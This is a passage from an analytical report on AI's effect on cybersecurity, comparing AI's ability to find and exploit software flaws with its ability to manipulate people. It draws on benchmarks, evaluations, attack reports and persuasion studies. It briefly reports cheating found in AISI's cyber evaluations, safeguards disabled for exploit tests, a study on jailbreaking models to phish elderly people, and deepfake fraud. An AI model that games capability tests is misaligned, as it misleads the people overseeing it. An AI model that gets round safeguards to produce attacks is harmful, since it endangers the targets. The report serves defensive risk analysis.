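These exponents come from research that predates current AI models, so they do not show which pattern AI follows. But an intelligence explosion would presumably produce systems that keep inventing new ways to search, as people do. Defenders might then take much longer to gain the advantage than the ten-flaw example suggests.

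Equal progress in attack and defence has a different effect in models where flaws keep arriving. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), flaws join a queue and leave it when someone deals with them. The queue's typical length stays the same if AI speeds up both attack and defence fourfold, but grows substantially if AI speeds up only attack. If everything in such a model happens four times as fast, successful attacks do too, even though the queue doesn't grow. Under the stricter condition in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the expected total number of exploits stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both the discovery of flaws and the capacity to patch them. A defender who patches very quickly can therefore still fail to contain the total if AI-assisted attackers outpace the discovery of flaws.

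Defenders may also fail to keep up. Murphy and Stone argue that the usual reasoning about attack and defence describes large technology companies better than the many firms that spend little on security. In the ten-flaw example, if the defender's effort stays at two units while the attacker's rises to ten, the attacker has eight usable flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, but many firms leave flaws unpatched long after a fix exists. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, gives the growing cost of running the most capable AI models as another reason why AI may favour attackers.

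Garfinkel and Dafoe leave social engineering to future work, and it is doubtful that their result applies to it. The result assumes, among other things, that fully protecting any one point leaves the attacker almost no chance there, and that the defender has enough resources to fully protect every point. Removing a software flaw meets the first condition for that flaw, but training an employee does not, because even a well-trained person can be deceived on a bad day, and new people join every month. A long contest could therefore leave a company's software with no flaws to exploit but its staff still open to deception, unless the company changes its systems so that a deceived employee can do little harm. That possibility fits the conclusion of CSET's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that cyber conflict is too varied for a single answer on whether AI favours attack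 or defence.

### Systems that nobody has bothered to attack

Many insecure systems have been safe only because hacking was costly and attackers had richer or easier targets. Their owners have therefore had little reason to secure them. Manheim, in *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, calls this being "secure by apathy". His examples include unpatched email servers, internet-connected alarm clocks and toy drones. If AI makes attacks much cheaper, these systems become worth attacking even if they are no less secure than before.

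In the cost model, this could happen abruptly. Suppose that breaking into a small company is worth $20,000 to an attacker. At the original costs of $202,000 through software and $50,000 through people, neither route is profitable. With labour a hundred times cheaper, the costs fall to $4,000 and $10,400, and both are. A company worth $7,000 to the attacker also becomes a profitable target, but only through software. More persuasive AI would make targeting its people profitable too.

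A similar threshold appears in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), where a defender chooses how much to invest and an attacker then decides how hard to try. In one numerical example, once the attacker's effort costs enough, the defender's existing protection deters the attack and the defender invests no more. If AI lowers that cost, protection that was sufficient can become insufficient.

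This kind of neglect affects both routes. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. Some of these businesses may have correctly judged that an attack was unlikely, but they did so when attacks needed more human labour.

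Attackers' lack of interest has probably protected obscure software better than it has protected people. A generic scam message costs almost nothing to send, so ordinary people already receive plenty. Manheim notes that hacking accounts for only a small fraction of the nearly $20 billion in yearly internet crime losses reported to the FBI, and that most of the rest comes from scams. But ordinary people have largely been spared deception by someone who has studied them individually, because that used to take too much labour. Cheap AI could therefore expose neglected devices to their first serious attacks, and expose people who already receive crude scams to much better ones.

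Attackers may also have left so many systems alone to avoid doing so much damage that governments feel compelled to respond. Cheaper labour would not remove that motive. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint is harder to maintain when more people can attack, and that attackers cannot reliably predict the damage. The group accused of the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said afterwards that it had not meant to cause widespread shortages. AI may also make attackers harder to identify, since investigators rely partly on reused tools and on habits such as working hours. That would also lower the risk of arrest, which the cost model assumes AI does not reduce.

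## How good has AI become at finding and exploiting software flaws?

In the cost model, software attacks became much cheaper once AI did the skilled labour. That labour has three stages: finding a flaw, building an exploit for it, and completing the intrusion, which means getting from the first machine to the data or system the attacker is after. A group that finds a flaw in the freight company's customer server gains nothing if it can't build the exploit. Even with an exploit, it gains little if the administrator notices the intrusion and disconnects the server before the group copies any files.

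AI is now very good at finding flaws, and the best models can build exploits for some of the most widely used software. It is much less certain that AI can complete an intrusion against a company that is watching for one, because most tests used undefended networks.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), seven teams entered systems that used language models to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI credits. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand so that the models could not recall them from their training data.

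The corrected version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists' systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws. The finalists' systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the average task cost about $152. Axios reported that they found 77% and patched 61% of 70 planted flaws, but the corrected page explains that there were only 63. One sentence on that page gives the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but it is the share of planted flaws, since 43 is 80% of 54.

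Language models were only partly responsible for these results. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs, it found 34 of the 63 flaws by itself. The teams' systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, mainly because of language models. Fifteen of those 22 were in tasks that pointed the system to a recent change in the code, which left much less code to search. The models helped most with Java programs, where the fuzzer found only 4 of 23 flaws, partly because many of those programs accept only inputs in a complicated format.

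The paper is frank about the systems' failures, although many of its authors work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through the final. A system that just applied standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to supply an input that made the program crash or misbehave. It did not have to build an exploit, so the final tested only how well systems could find and repair flaws.

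### New flaws in widely used programs

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's model found and exploited zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, in every major operating system and every major web browser. They tested it on current software instead of a fixed set of old flaws, partly because a model cannot have memorised a flaw nobody knew about. One of the flaws it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It allowed an outsider to crash a machine but not to take it over.

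About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, costing less than $20,000 in total, found the 27-year-old flaw and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the total is a better guide to what an attacker would pay.

Anthropic also claims to have found thousands of other serious flaws. This is harder to check because more than 99% were still unpatched when it published, so it withheld the details. Professional reviewers examined 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. But Anthropic sends reviewers its most severe findings first, so the rest may not hold up as well.

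Even so, the evidence is stronger for finding flaws than for the other two stages. A crash is easy to reproduce, software makers have confirmed and fixed some of the flaws, and the results come from several organisations using different models.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

A flaw that crashes a program may be no use to a thief, who usually has to turn it into control over what the program does, while modern defences make the program's behaviour hard to predict. *ExploitBench* (2026) describes gaining this control as an entirely separate skill from triggering the flaw.

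*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. All the models tested could trigger the flaws. Claude Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model did so in any case under the same conditions.

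*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that uses 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the model receives a description and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to build an exploit.

| Model | Working exploits | Share of 898 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13.4% |
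| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0.4% |

These figures are for programs with their standard defences switched off, and switching them on cut the success rates substantially, though not to zero. The developers had also disabled the safeguards that normally make their models refuse such work. But the models had only two hours for a task that can take a specialist weeks, and a real attacker could let them run for longer.

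AI's ability to exploit software flaws rose abruptly between model generations. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment.

Models can also use a published patch to identify the flaw it fixes and build an exploit for it. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches and another 8 from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Such exploits are a serious risk to the freight company, which leaves patches uninstalled for weeks.

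### Results from autumn 2026

In October, Anthropic said that an unreleased model had built five working exploit chains, which combine several flaws to get past successive layers of protection, in laboratory tests, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026). The targets included Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux, and their makers have since patched the flaws.

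A cheaper model that anyone can download now has some of the same ability. Epoch AI, a research non-profit, tested GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to the Russian news report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). The model had access to fixes that Firefox's developers had published in the code but not yet released to users. It built attacks that worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each time, at a reported cost of about $1,000. The attacks could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page.

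All six attacks seem to have used the same undisclosed flaw to escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. This makes them weaker evidence than six unrelated successes. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox on 27 October. A similar attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. This difference suggests that good defences still help a lot, at least against this model.

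In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months. Epoch AI's result came only five months later, though GLM 5.3 may not match Mythos Preview in every respect. AISI estimates that recent open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them.

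### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its models' cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the top level, Critical, if it can find zero-days, from minor to severe, in many hardened critical systems that are in use, and build working exploits for them with no human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. "Hardened" means that the owner or maker has added extra protections.

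In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, confirmed that Astra was the first to be rated Critical. In expert-led tests, Astra escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

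Irregular, a security company that tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, reached a more cautious conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the "Elite" category. It also found a zero-day in a widely used database system and built an exploit that ran commands on the server. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra's exploit for a common browser worked with the sandbox switched off.

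Irregular's conclusion is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rating. Irregular and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened", and OpenAI's experts may have given the model more help or more computing power. OpenAI's definition also doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". But both sets of tests support the narrower claim that Astra can find new flaws in important software and build exploits for some of them.

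### Simulated intrusions

The best public evidence on complete intrusions comes from AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. An attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

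In important ways, these ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended company. AISI notes that they have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that a model loses nothing by setting off alarms. As an illustration, suppose a defender had a 5% chance of noticing and expelling the intruder at each of the 32 steps. A model that finishes 60% of its attempts on the undefended network would then finish only about 12%. Real detection chances would vary from step to step, but even modest defences could make a long attack much less likely to succeed.

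The ranges also begin after the attacker has gained initial access. A model's score therefore shows what an intruder might do once inside the freight company's network, but not whether it is easier to get in by calling the clerk or by exploiting the server.

### How quickly the length of tasks is growing

AISI also estimates how fast models are improving at shorter cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a self-contained system. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, then estimates the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

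In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its blog listed no newer estimate by late November 2026.

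Leaving out any one model changes the 4.7-month figure only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The larger problem is that the test's tasks are now too short for the models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can't show how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail.

Other factors could also raise or lower the estimate. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It also limits how much computing a model can use on each task, which keeps results comparable but understates what the newest models can do. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Undetected cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is.

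### What attackers have done with AI

Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, wrote in March 2026 that it did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. Since then, Google and other investigators have reported several cases where AI did an important part of the work.

In May, Google reported what it believed was the first zero-day exploit that criminals had built with AI. The exploit bypassed the two-factor login of a popular administration tool. The criminals planned to use it on many victims at once, but their mistakes probably hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

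A more successful campaign in late August used two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Security researchers showed that language models could produce working exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Four days later, investigators reported that an attacker had hit hundreds of organisations, probably using AI to build the exploits and choose targets (Infobae, *Google detectó hackers que usan IA para fabricar ataques*, 2026). The attacker took control of the main administrator account within minutes of getting in. This is evidence of fast intrusions, but it is uncertain how much of the work AI did.

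In November, Google described exploit_agent, a system that needed no human between the publication of a patch and the attack. It looked for the flaw that the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Google's analysts found the system, alongside data stolen from victims, on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. Google has not named the operator. Such discoveries probably give a skewed picture, since a more careful operator would not have left the server open.

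In the same month, AI agents took full control of a university server by exploiting a zero-day in MONAI Label, a program for labelling medical images, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, reports that the agents spent a day trying to break in before they succeeded. Amazon linked the operator to China, and MONAI Label's makers soon fixed the flaw, according to Bailey (2026), in *CVE-2026-133968 AI Agent Zero-Day, Drupal, Rackspace*. MONAI Label is a specialised program, so the attack fits the prediction that cheap AI labour would make it worthwhile to attack less common software.

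Most AI-assisted intrusions are still less sophisticated. According to Google, as reported by Help Net Security, attackers still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, but AI lets them work faster and on a larger scale. The tools leave traces that make them easier to catch. Many AI-written exploits also don't work. After the makers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did nothing appeared online, and security researchers had to check them one by one.

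Infobae reports that Google's counts of zero-day attacks have risen too, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged about 9.4, and August accounts for much of the increase. The counts also don't show which attackers used AI.

### Extending the trend to an intelligence explosion

Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to build exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If an intelligence explosion brought rapid progress in those skills, AI systems would probably become much better at attacking software too, even if no developer wanted them to.

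The doubling times are a poor guide to how far or how fast these abilities will grow, and AISI warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction. Starting from one hour, the length of task AI can complete would reach about 23 hours in three years if it doubled every eight months, but about 200 hours if it doubled every 4.7 months. Both estimates also come from a period when people did most AI research. An intelligence explosion would change that, so the doubling time might shrink, or progress might stall for lack of computing power.

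AI may also improve faster at some stages of an attack than at others. Irregular found that, across 22 short challenges, success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with Astra, while success at evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. The set is small, but if that pattern continued, better AI would help attackers break into many more systems without making them much harder to catch once inside.

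## How good has AI become at manipulating people?

In the cost model, attacking people became cheaper than attacking software again when AI raised the success rate of a deception from one in twenty to one in four. AI now changes people's opinions in text conversations more than champion debaters do. But attackers seldom need to change anyone's opinion, and there is much less evidence that AI is better than a skilled person at getting an employee to do something harmful.

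### What an intruder needs from people

The freight company's clerk already thought she should cooperate with IT support, so the man who phoned her only had to get her to approve one login request. He did not have to change her mind about anything. Most break-ins through people need a single act like this, such as clicking a link or resetting a password.

Some attackers need an employee's lasting cooperation. A spy who wants a company's designs may need an engineer to copy files for months, although the company has trained her to refuse and to report anyone who asks. Such cooperation matters most against organisations where one employee's mistake does little damage. Persuading the engineer that her employer is doing something wrong might help the spy, but an ordinary intruder has little use for changing people's opinions.

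In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as the kind of persuasion that gets round a person's reasoning, for example by misrepresenting the facts. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and found that it could change both beliefs and behaviour. But the model was not consistently more successful when it used manipulative tactics more often, so counting the tactics in its messages doesn't show how well they work.

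### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

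| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The changes are relative to the control group, and AI's effect was about 13 points. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. No individual persuader beat the AI by more than chance could explain.

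AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more opinions, and accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well.

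An attacker who impersonates a colleague would have to give up this advantage, because a real colleague couldn't type 300 words in a second. The AI would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and an attacker can run thousands of copies of it. The experiments used only text, so they don't show how persuasive AI would be on the phone.

AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That would do little to protect the freight company, since the clerk's approval lets the attacker in immediately. It matters more to the spy, who needs the engineer to keep cooperating.

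Earlier experiments suggested that AI persuades mainly through facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Conversations changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a single AI-written message did. But the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims.

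### From opinions to actions

The researchers who tested the debaters also ran an experiment with real money. After talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

But much of AI's lead came from larger donations. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with AI than with the fundraisers. An attacker usually needs to persuade someone who would otherwise refuse, so the 6-point difference is probably a better guide than the threefold difference in money.

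Getting someone to sign a petition is closer to what an attacker wants than changing their opinion, because signing is a single act. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed the most opinions were not the ones that got the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving people facts about the issue was one of the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures.

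The effect on signing was mostly among people who already supported the cause. The clerk is more like them than like a political opponent, since she already wants to help IT support. AI's success against the debaters is therefore weak evidence that it could get her to approve a login.

There is less direct evidence on phishing. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants gave 1,436 ratings of AI-written spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to the recipient. They found the messages fairly convincing, at 60 out of 100 on average, and said they would open the link in 36.9% of cases. But researchers had asked them to read the messages. In the simulated attacks that Verizon examined, the median click rate for email was 1.4%. Those emails were different, but a gap that large suggests stated intentions are a poor guide to what busy employees do.

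Researchers have also sent AI-written phishing emails to people who weren't expecting them. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI-written and human-written emails in a large educational organisation. Both kinds did about equally well overall, and the AI-written emails did better on one of three themes. The result is dated, but it shows that AI could already match people at writing phishing emails before the models of 2025 and 2026.

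Ethics limits what newer trials can test. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) says that measuring how well spear-phishing emails work on their targets raises substantial ethical concerns, so it instead asked participants how suspicious the emails seemed. For similar reasons, participants in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) heard only the openings of scam calls, in which the voice made no request. That can test whether people recognise a synthetic voice, but not whether they would do what it asked. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) did send AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and some of them clicked.

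### Fake executives and officials

Some criminals have stolen very large sums using deepfakes, AI-made imitations of a real person's face or voice. In early 2024, a finance employee in Hong Kong made 15 transfers totaling about $26 million after a video call in which every other participant was fake, according to TRT World's *Deepfake impersonators scam multinational firm into paying millions*. The employer was the engineering firm Arup, according to CIOL's *AI Becomes A Weapon as Cyberattacks Jump 18% Globally In 2025*. Hong Kong police said that the video was prerecorded and did not respond to the employee. The fraud therefore worked without the conversational skill that the persuasion experiments measure.

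In May 2026, police in Singapore said a man had lost at least $4.9 million, probably in Singapore dollars, after joining a Zoom call with what looked like the prime minister and other officials (The Straits Times' *Victim loses at least $4.9m in scam involving deepfakes of PM Wong*). The criminals had prepared him with WhatsApp messages, a forged letter of guarantee and a non-disclosure agreement.

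A larger case has yet to come to trial. In November 2026, American prosecutors announced charges against three people over about $129 million in losses, according to The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the group used AI to imitate chief executives' voices, and sometimes their faces, on calls to employees who handled payments. One of the defendants, working from a handwritten script, then allegedly posed as a lawyer and told the employee where to send the money, so even in the prosecutors' account AI did only part of the deceiving.

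Most of the group's attempts probably failed. The six victims listed in IBTimes UK's *Three Men Indicted Over Alleged $129 Million AI Fraud Using Fake CEOs* lost about $32 million, an average of $5.3 million each. At that average, the alleged total of $129 million would mean about 24 victims. The listed cases may be unusually large, but even if the average loss were $1 million, there would be only 129 victims among the thousands of companies the group allegedly targeted.

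Criminals can also impersonate people without a deepfake. In August 2026 a general manager in Mumbai sent 19.8 million rupees to someone who had posed as a director on WhatsApp using only the director's name and photograph, according to India TV News' *Mumbai 'boss scam' exposes new cyber fraud tactic* (2026). Some victims of AI impersonation might therefore have paid even if no AI had been used.

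These were all payment frauds, and the reports don't mention anyone breaking into a computer system. But a voice that can persuade an accountant to send money might also persuade a help desk to reset a password.

### Lasting cooperation

A small trial in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, comes closest to testing lasting cooperation. For seven days, 22 volunteers each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. The human partners had six hours of training in methods taken from scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human partners with 18% (about four).

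The volunteers also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages. One called it "a very good listener". When the AI forgot a name or introduced itself twice, a simple excuse usually satisfied the volunteers.

Persuading these volunteers to install an app is much easier than recruiting the engineer. The researchers had told them to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, and installing an app is a small favour that nobody had trained them to refuse. The two partners also recommended different apps, which may account for some of the difference.

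In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), employees received training and simulated phishing emails over twelve months. The emails came from fixed templates, so the study doesn't measure how well an AI could manipulate an employee by building a relationship with them. No known study measures AI manipulation of well-trained staff over months. There is therefore the least evidence about the best-defended organisations, where an attacker is most likely to need lasting cooperation from staff.

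The researchers behind the WhatsApp trial also interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of romance scams, most of them trafficking victims whom criminal groups had forced to work. The groups gave the last stage, when the target hands over the money, to their most experienced people because they thought it needed too much improvisation to leave to anyone else or to AI. But the interviews ended in 2025, and the groups may have underestimated what AI could do.

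### Why manipulation might become much stronger

Some writers expect AI to become far more manipulative than any person. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a GPT-3-era essay on AI risk, quotes a scenario in which a superintelligence finds a pattern of sounds that hypnotizes anyone who hears it. The essay sets such ideas aside and assumes that AI manipulates no better than the most skilled con artist. It still concludes that the danger is considerable, because an AI could also be faster, remember more and plan better. The case for stronger manipulation rests on more ordinary advantages, namely personal data, patience, the number of attempts and the ability to learn from replies.

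Personal data has helped less than many people feared, at least with opinions. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information such as a participant's age, politics and existing views, which added only 0.43 points to the average change in opinion. Personal data made more difference in *Engineered Persuasion*, where each additional level of personal detail raised the odds of choosing to open the link by 28%. Going from the lowest level to the highest would roughly double the odds.

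An attacker would probably use personal data differently anyway, since knowing which supplier the clerk pays on Fridays is much more useful than knowing her politics. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an earlier trial with 7,225 students in which fake emails drew clicks from 13.3% on average, but from 37.3% when the email threatened their course registration. That story drew nearly three times the average response without any AI. An AI that could find the right story for each employee might do the same at a much larger scale.

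Patience is a more convincing advantage. In one scam operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did nothing but contact victims and build trust, mostly by text and from scripts. AI could take over much of that work. Insiders said the main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. That may no longer be true, since AI keeps getting cheaper to run.

Many parallel attempts help an attacker who will accept any victim, and the alleged $129 million fraud seems to have depended on them. But a spy who needs one particular engineer can't make up for that engineer's refusal by asking a thousand other people.

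AI can also learn which replies are persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's opinion most, then used it to choose among at least twelve possible replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of freely available models but only about 0.6 to that of the best commercial ones. It made a small model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Criminals get similar feedback whenever someone clicks or pays, so they could use it to improve a cheap model of their own and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones.

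Such feedback comes only as fast as people respond. At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations take about 8,400 hours of people's time, although an attacker could hold many at once and better AI might need fewer.

### Why there might be a ceiling

The simplest limit on AI persuasion is that people ignore messages, whereas participants in the persuasion experiments had agreed to talk and were paid for it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage may be a greater obstacle for persuasive AI than choosing the right technique. This limit protects the clerk less at work than at home, because answering messages is part of her job.

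Distrust of strangers limits AI manipulation less than one might expect. The AI in the experiments persuaded strangers, although it asked little of them. Attackers can also avoid that distrust by impersonating people their victims have good reason to trust, as they did in Hong Kong and Singapore.

Several frauds have failed because someone checked. An employee of a New York investment bank authorised a transfer of about $2.8 million to the alleged $129 million group, but the bank's back office stopped it, according to IBTimes UK. CIOL reports that criminals cloned the voice and accent of Ferrari's chief executive, but failed when an executive asked a question only the real chief executive could answer. In the Singapore and Mumbai cases, the victims had already paid by the time they contacted the real person and learned the truth.

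Criminals seem to understand this. The handwritten script allegedly discouraged employees from discussing the deal with colleagues, and the non-disclosure agreement in Singapore probably had the same purpose. AI can also impersonate the colleagues a victim might consult, as the Hong Kong call showed. However persuasive it became, AI would have much more trouble if the clerk checked with them in person or rang a number she already had.

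Persuasion may improve only slowly as models grow. In the 2025 experiments, each tenfold increase in the computing used for training added about 1.6 points to the change in opinion. If that continued, a thousandfold increase would add less than 5 points. Psychology may also limit how far one conversation can move anyone's opinion.

But models can also improve without getting bigger. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers thought were the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. An intelligence explosion would speed up research into training methods too, so slow gains from size do not prove a ceiling.

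The newest models may also depart from this pattern. The fundraisers in the donation experiment competed against Claude Opus 4.6. The later Claude Mythos Preview built about ten times as many working exploits as Opus 4.6 in the largest test, but the experiments can't show whether persuasion improved as much. They also mainly measure opinions. Shifts in opinion did not predict who would sign a petition, so a limit on changing opinions might not apply to getting people to act.

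Attacking people could become about as cheap as attacking software without AI being superhuman at persuasion. In the WhatsApp trial, AI succeeded about two and a half times as often as the human partners. If the same held for deceiving employees in the cost model, the success rate would rise from 5% to 12.5%. With labour a hundred times cheaper, an entry through people would then cost $4,160, compared with $4,000 through software. If AI were only as good as people, as in the 2024 phishing trial, an entry through people would cost $10,400. However, the model's numbers are invented, and 22 volunteers are a weak basis for predicting what employees will do.

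## Which can defenders fix faster, software or human weak points?

Those who expect people to become the main weakness usually argue that AI could find and fix software flaws, rewrite old programs in safer languages, and eventually prove that new programs do only what they should. Nobody can do anything comparable to human psychology, so attackers would turn to employees as software became harder to attack. In Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security expert Bruce Schneier imagines an optimistic future of this kind, in which better software pushes attackers "up the stack", towards users and their passwords.

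The argument has two problems. A software patch protects nobody until someone installs it, which often takes weeks. And a company can limit what a deceived employee is able to do without changing employees' psychology.

### Finding, repairing and rewriting code

The maker of a program can search it for flaws before anyone else has a copy. Murphy and Stone give the example of Google, which used AI to find a flaw in the SQLite database engine that human reviewers had missed, and fixed it before release, so no customer had to install a patch. Schneier expects this kind of search to become a normal part of software development. He thinks new software could then have no easily findable flaws, though it would probably still have some that are hard to find.

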